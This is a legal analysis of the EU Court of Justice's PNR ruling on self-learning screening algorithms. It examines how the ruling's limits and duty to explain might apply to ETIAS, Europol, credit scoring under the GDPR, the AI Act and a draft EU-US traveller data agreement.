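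The legality of a rule found by machine learning depends on whether the exclusion applies to preparing criteria as well as to screening. The directive lets units analyse passenger data to create new criteria, and the Court did not say which methods they may use. But Kuşkonmaz understands pre-determined criteria as rules that designers write, not merely patterns found in data. Paragraph 199 gives her some support, since it refers to the authorities' own findings and experience.

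Suppose a program finds that smugglers often book on Tuesdays and travel with one bag. If an officer turns this pattern into a rule, a judge can see which passengers match it, but not why booking on a Tuesday should make anyone a suspect. The officer should therefore test the pattern on other data and look for a reason behind it before adopting it, since otherwise the human intervention is only a formal approval of what the program found.

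The best defence of the frozen neural network is that its weights stay fixed until people replace it, so it does not modify anything by itself. A unit would still struggle to show that the network takes account of exonerating circumstances, as the Court requires. It is also doubtful whether a pattern that nobody can put into words is a "criterion", and paragraph 180 does not allow methods that the directive does not mention.

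Publishing the network's code would not solve the problem. Rotenberg distinguishes transparency from traceability, which concerns how a particular decision was reached. With the code and weights, an expert could repeat the calculation for a passenger and still be unable to say which details of the booking mattered. Some tools estimate which details had the most influence, but a court would have to decide whether an estimate is good enough.

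Monthly sign-off answers the textual argument if the officer reviews the changes themselves. An officer who sees only that the new version caught more smugglers in a test has approved its performance without knowing its criteria. Even a careful review of the whole model would not explain why it flagged a particular passenger the following week. With the points system, the officer can see that cash payment now counts for two points instead of three and ask why, and a reviewer can still add up each passenger's score. Among systems that learn from data, a points system like this probably has the best chance of being lawful.

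A unit might also buy software that can update itself, then switch that function off. The Court's phrase "capable of modifying" might still cover such software, so the unit would be safer removing the function altogether.

A language model raises a different problem because its instructions can be in ordinary words. One criterion might be that a passenger's luggage does not fit the length of the stay. Officers can set that wording in advance, but the model's weights determine what counts as a poor fit. If the supplier releases a new version, the system may flag different passengers even though the wording has not changed.

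The model can also write a reason for each hit, but this reason is generated text that need not describe what produced the hit, even if it looks like the explanation the Court wants. The model might cite the luggage when the passenger's nationality made the difference. The unit could test for this by changing the nationality in the record and running the screening again. If the hit disappeared, the stated reason was at best incomplete. This test finds only the influences that someone thinks to check.

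It would be safer to use the language model before the screening starts, to help an officer turn the vague sentence into a precise rule, such as no checked luggage on a trip of more than three weeks. Once the officer had checked the rule, an ordinary program could apply it, and anyone reviewing a hit could compare the rule with the booking.

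## Whether the limit applies beyond air passenger data

Police forces, border agencies and other public authorities screen people under many laws that do not contain the PNR Directive's word "pre-determined". Whether the limit on self-learning systems applies under those laws depends on its legal basis. If the limit rests only on the Directive's wording, it applies only to passenger data, and the EU legislature could remove it by changing that wording. If it also rests on the Charter, it applies wherever EU law applies, and ordinary legislation cannot remove it.

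Paragraph 194 of *Ligue des droits humains* relies on the directive, while the argument from opacity in paragraph 195 relies on the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. Visa applicants have the same right as air passengers, so the argument from opacity is the one that might extend to other systems.

### The case for and against extending it

The Court required authorities to check computer hits long before it considered machine learning. Biltgen recounts *Commission v Spain* (2006), in which Spain had turned away two Algerians married to Spanish citizens because Germany had entered alerts on them in the Schengen Information System without giving reasons. The Court held that Spain had broken EU law by acting on the alerts without checking whether either person was a genuine and serious threat. The case concerned the free movement rights of EU citizens' families, not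 the Charter, but the difficulty was similar because the Spanish authorities did not know the reasons for the hits.

The rulings on automated analysis offer some further support for applying the limit beyond passenger data. Opinion 1/15 and *La Quadrature du Net* both rest on the Charter, and both refer to models and criteria established in advance. This was probably only a description, since the Court understood the Canadian and French systems to work that way and nobody had asked it about criteria that change by themselves. If it were a condition, the whole of paragraph 194 would apply well beyond passenger data.

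Thönnes and Vavoula make a broader case in *The Future of the European Security Architecture*, a collection edited by Brouwer, Guild and colleagues (2023). They accept that the Court tailored some of its standards to passenger data, but argue that the risks it was responding to, such as false suspicion and hidden discrimination, arise whenever an authority searches a large pool of data for unknown threats.

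The limit may not apply beyond air passenger data, because the Court was interpreting a directive and did not have to decide whether the Charter alone forbids self-learning systems. It also worded its remarks on opacity cautiously. Proportionality depends on how serious the interference is. Passenger screening covers everyone who flies into or out of the EU, whereas a program that sorts evidence about people already under investigation affects far fewer people, and the investigators have other grounds for suspicion.

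The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, the EU's general data protection law for the police, is also more permissive. It allows national or EU law to authorise fully automated decisions that harm someone, provided that the person can at least obtain human intervention.

Hand-written rules also cannot do every task. In 2022 the European Commission proposed that courts or independent authorities could order messaging and hosting companies to search for child sexual abuse material. Software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint, much as a Passenger Information Unit checks a name against a database. To find new images, as Thönnes and Vavoula explain, companies would have to train software on known ones and run it on all their users' messages. Excluding learned models altogether would therefore prevent companies from searching for new images.

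Thönnes and Vavoula think the proposal conflicts with the 2022 ruling anyway, because of its opacity, its likely error rate and the lack of precise rules for human review. The opacity argument seems weaker here than for air passengers, because a reviewer can usually judge an image without knowing why the software flagged it, but can't tell from a booking that the traveller is a smuggler. Family photographs and pictures of teenagers can still be hard to classify. The more serious objection to the proposal is that strangers would read people's private messages to correct the software's mistakes.

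This suggests that paragraph 195 applies beyond air passenger data as a duty to explain, and that the duty is stricter where people cannot check the result by other means. Such a duty would rule out many self-learning systems, as well as systems that have stopped learning but that nobody can explain, though it would not rule out a system merely because it learns.

### How German courts have used the ruling

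On 16 February 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that laws in Hesse and Hamburg on automated police data analysis were unconstitutional because they let the police combine and search large amounts of data under conditions that were too loose. Citing *Ligue des droits humains*, it warned that self-learning systems may move away from what people originally programmed and become increasingly hard to understand. It treated this as a factor that can make an interference with fundamental rights more serious and so require stricter conditions, but it did not hold that the police may never use such systems.

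The judgment applies the German constitution, so it does not settle what the Charter requires. But it shows that a court can use the argument from opacity without relying on the word "pre-determined".

The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden has applied the ruling to passenger data itself. According to Thönnes and Vavoula, it decided that the German legislature must reform the national passenger data law and may not leave implementation of the ruling entirely to the Passenger Information Unit. If other courts agree, an authority could not fix a defective screening law by adopting good internal guidelines.

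### Credit scores and the duty to explain

The same Wiesbaden court sent the Court of Justice a question about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose which data it had used or how it had weighted them, calling this a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

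In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court interpreted Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It held that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. Biltgen notes that the Court wanted to close a gap in protection. Under SCHUFA's reading, the lender would have had to explain its decision without being able to, because only SCHUFA could explain the score and it would have had no duty to do so.

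The GDPR does not cover police screening for crime, but the reasoning is still useful there. If reviewers approved nearly every hit, the hit would in effect be the decision. Reviewers of passenger data reject most hits, so overall the decision would probably count as theirs, though perhaps not for hits generated by screening criteria.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned what a company must explain about an automated assessment of a customer. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she could not afford it. When she asked for the reasons, the information she received suggested that her credit was particularly good.

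Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour proposed that the company tell her the method, the criteria and their weighting in terms she could understand, but said it need not normally disclose the algorithm. If even this might reveal a trade secret, the company should give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which would decide how much she could see. In its judgment of February 2025, the Court likewise required the company to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, though it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

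The GDPR regulates opaque scoring mainly by requiring explanations, while the PNR judgment excludes self-learning systems outright. Under the GDPR, a lender may use a model that keeps learning if the lender has a legal basis for the automated decision and can explain the result. A lender that cannot explain the result breaches the GDPR, so the regulation in effect also rules out models whose results are truly inexplicable.

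The two regimes could still differ on what counts as an explanation. A lender can test an opaque model by varying its inputs and report that a customer would have passed with €300 more in monthly income. A Passenger Information Unit could test a booking the same way, but paragraph 211 entitles a judge to examine the criteria themselves, which a few test results would not reveal.

There are good reasons to hold the state to a stricter standard than private companies. Travellers cannot switch border authorities the way customers can switch lenders, and being suspected of terrorism can do more harm than being refused a phone contract.

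### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some police uses of AI and permits most others under conditions. The police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on a profile or personality traits, but AI may support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrowly defined cases. A learned model that flagged passengers as likely criminals from their bookings alone would come close to falling under the first ban.

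Most other sensitive uses are "high-risk", which means they are lawful under the Act if developers and users meet certain duties. Examples include profiling suspects during an investigation, assessing the security risk a traveller poses, and using lie detectors at the border. Developers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. People affected by a decision have a right, with exceptions, to an explanation of the AI's role in it.

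The Act expressly allows high-risk systems to keep learning in use. Developers of systems that do so must limit feedback loops, in which a system's own biased results become its training data. Paragraph 194 is much stricter about learning in use.

The Act does not override the judgment, because classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful under other legislation. A unit that screened passengers with a self-learning system would still breach the PNR Directive, even if the system met every requirement in the Act. The Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably does not apply to hand-written passenger criteria.

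A new regulation also could not lower what the Charter requires. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, so a regulation that conflicts with it is invalid, as the Data Retention Directive was. The legislature could delete "pre-determined" from the PNR Directive, which would remove the basis for paragraph 194. Anyone who then challenged a self-learning system would have to rely on the argument from opacity, and the Court would have to decide how much of the exclusion the Charter supports.

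The AI Act's bans on predicting crime and on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025, but its duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for policing and border control systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026. The original Act also gave the EU's large migration and police databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were already in use by August 2027. Until the duties apply, people who challenge such systems have to rely mainly on the Charter, data protection law and the legislation on each system.

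### The screening rules of ETIAS

One of those databases is ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System. Under a 2018 regulation, people who do not need a visa for the Schengen area must apply online for permission to travel. Software compares their answers with "specific risk indicators" for security, irregular migration and epidemics. The regulation calls the rules for this screening "an algorithm enabling profiling". The indicators combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.

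Thönnes and Vavoula describe the ETIAS algorithms as potentially self-learning, but the regulation gives good reason to think they may not be. It requires the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, to define, assess, revise and delete the indicators. A system that changed them without supervision would take over the unit's task. The argument in paragraph 194 could therefore apply to ETIAS, because its regulation also makes people responsible for the criteria, though in different words.

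Machine learning could still be used at an earlier stage. The risks behind the indicators are identified partly from statistics, such as unusually high rates of overstaying in a particular group of travellers. A program could find such groups and propose indicators for officials to adopt. The legality of this probably depends on whether the officials can justify the pattern, as with passenger criteria found by machine learning.

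ETIAS does worse on explanations. The Central Unit verifies a hit and passes it to a national unit, which assesses the risk. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that national staff will understand rules that Frontex designed, and they find no clear standards for the assessment in the regulation. The refusal form has a free-text field, but nothing specifies how detailed the reasons must be. An applicant might learn only the general ground for the refusal, which would fall short of what paragraph 210 requires for passengers. A national unit could give proper reasons, but only if someone at Frontex can tell it why the rule matched.

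### The Europol proposal

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol may currently store data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects and victims, and only in connection with existing investigations. According to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), the proposal would let Europol collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide later whether the data are relevant. Europol would also have a larger role in developing AI tools for the police.

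The Commission wants to "eliminate the need for manual handling of data". This would be harmless if it only spared officers from copying records between systems, but a serious problem if it meant that nobody checked a hit before the police acted on it. The PNR Directive's wording does not govern Europol's own analysis, so an objection to self-learning software there would have to rest on the Charter or on Europol's rules. The breadth of the data would strengthen the objection, because analysing data on people with no known link to crime is a more serious interference than analysing data on suspects.

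### The draft agreement with the United States

Since 2022 the United States has required countries in its visa waiver programme to agree to share information on travellers. According to Eunews, these agreements are due by 31 December 2026. The Council of the EU (2025) authorised the Commission to negotiate a common framework for them. A leaked draft from April 2026, the Council of the EU's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), contains several rules on automated processing.

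Under that draft, American authorities could send an automated query to a European country's databases if they had reason to believe that a traveller might pose a genuine risk. The reason could be a pattern or a trend analysis, and the draft does not require that people set the pattern or be able to explain it. If the query produced a match, the European system would automatically confirm it in near real time and, where available, send identity details and a photograph.

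If the country's own agreement with the United States provided for it, the European authority would also have to assess the traveller's risk immediately and, for queries from the border, report back in near real time. The draft requires a human assessment only before the authority sends any further information. EDRi (2026) argues that the deadlines would make meaningful review of the earlier steps impossible, and that travellers could be detained because of a mistake in a European police file.

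EDRi also objects to Article 21 of the draft, which would allow fully automated decisions with serious consequences if domestic law authorised them. This criticism needs some qualification, because the article also requires safeguards, including the possibility of human intervention, and so resembles the EU's Law Enforcement Directive. But for the mass screening of passengers, Opinion 1/15 required a person to re-examine a hit before the authorities took any measure against the traveller. A right to request human intervention afterwards is much less useful if border guards have already detained the traveller.

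A second draft, from June, changed little. Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) reports that the draft raised the threshold to a "serious and genuine" risk, and that its only change to the data protection rules was a yearly review of how long authorities keep the information. The Commission agreed a text with the United States in September and described its safeguards as clear and robust. According to Euractiv's *Données des voyageurs* (2026), the member states' governments and the European Parliament still had to approve the text.

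Before the EU concludes the agreement, the Parliament or a member state can ask the Court whether it is compatible with the Charter, as the Parliament did with the Canadian one. If the final text, like the April draft, includes nothing on how the Americans derive their patterns, the Court could not rely on a phrase like "pre-determined criteria" and would have to decide whether the Charter itself limits the software that picks out travellers.
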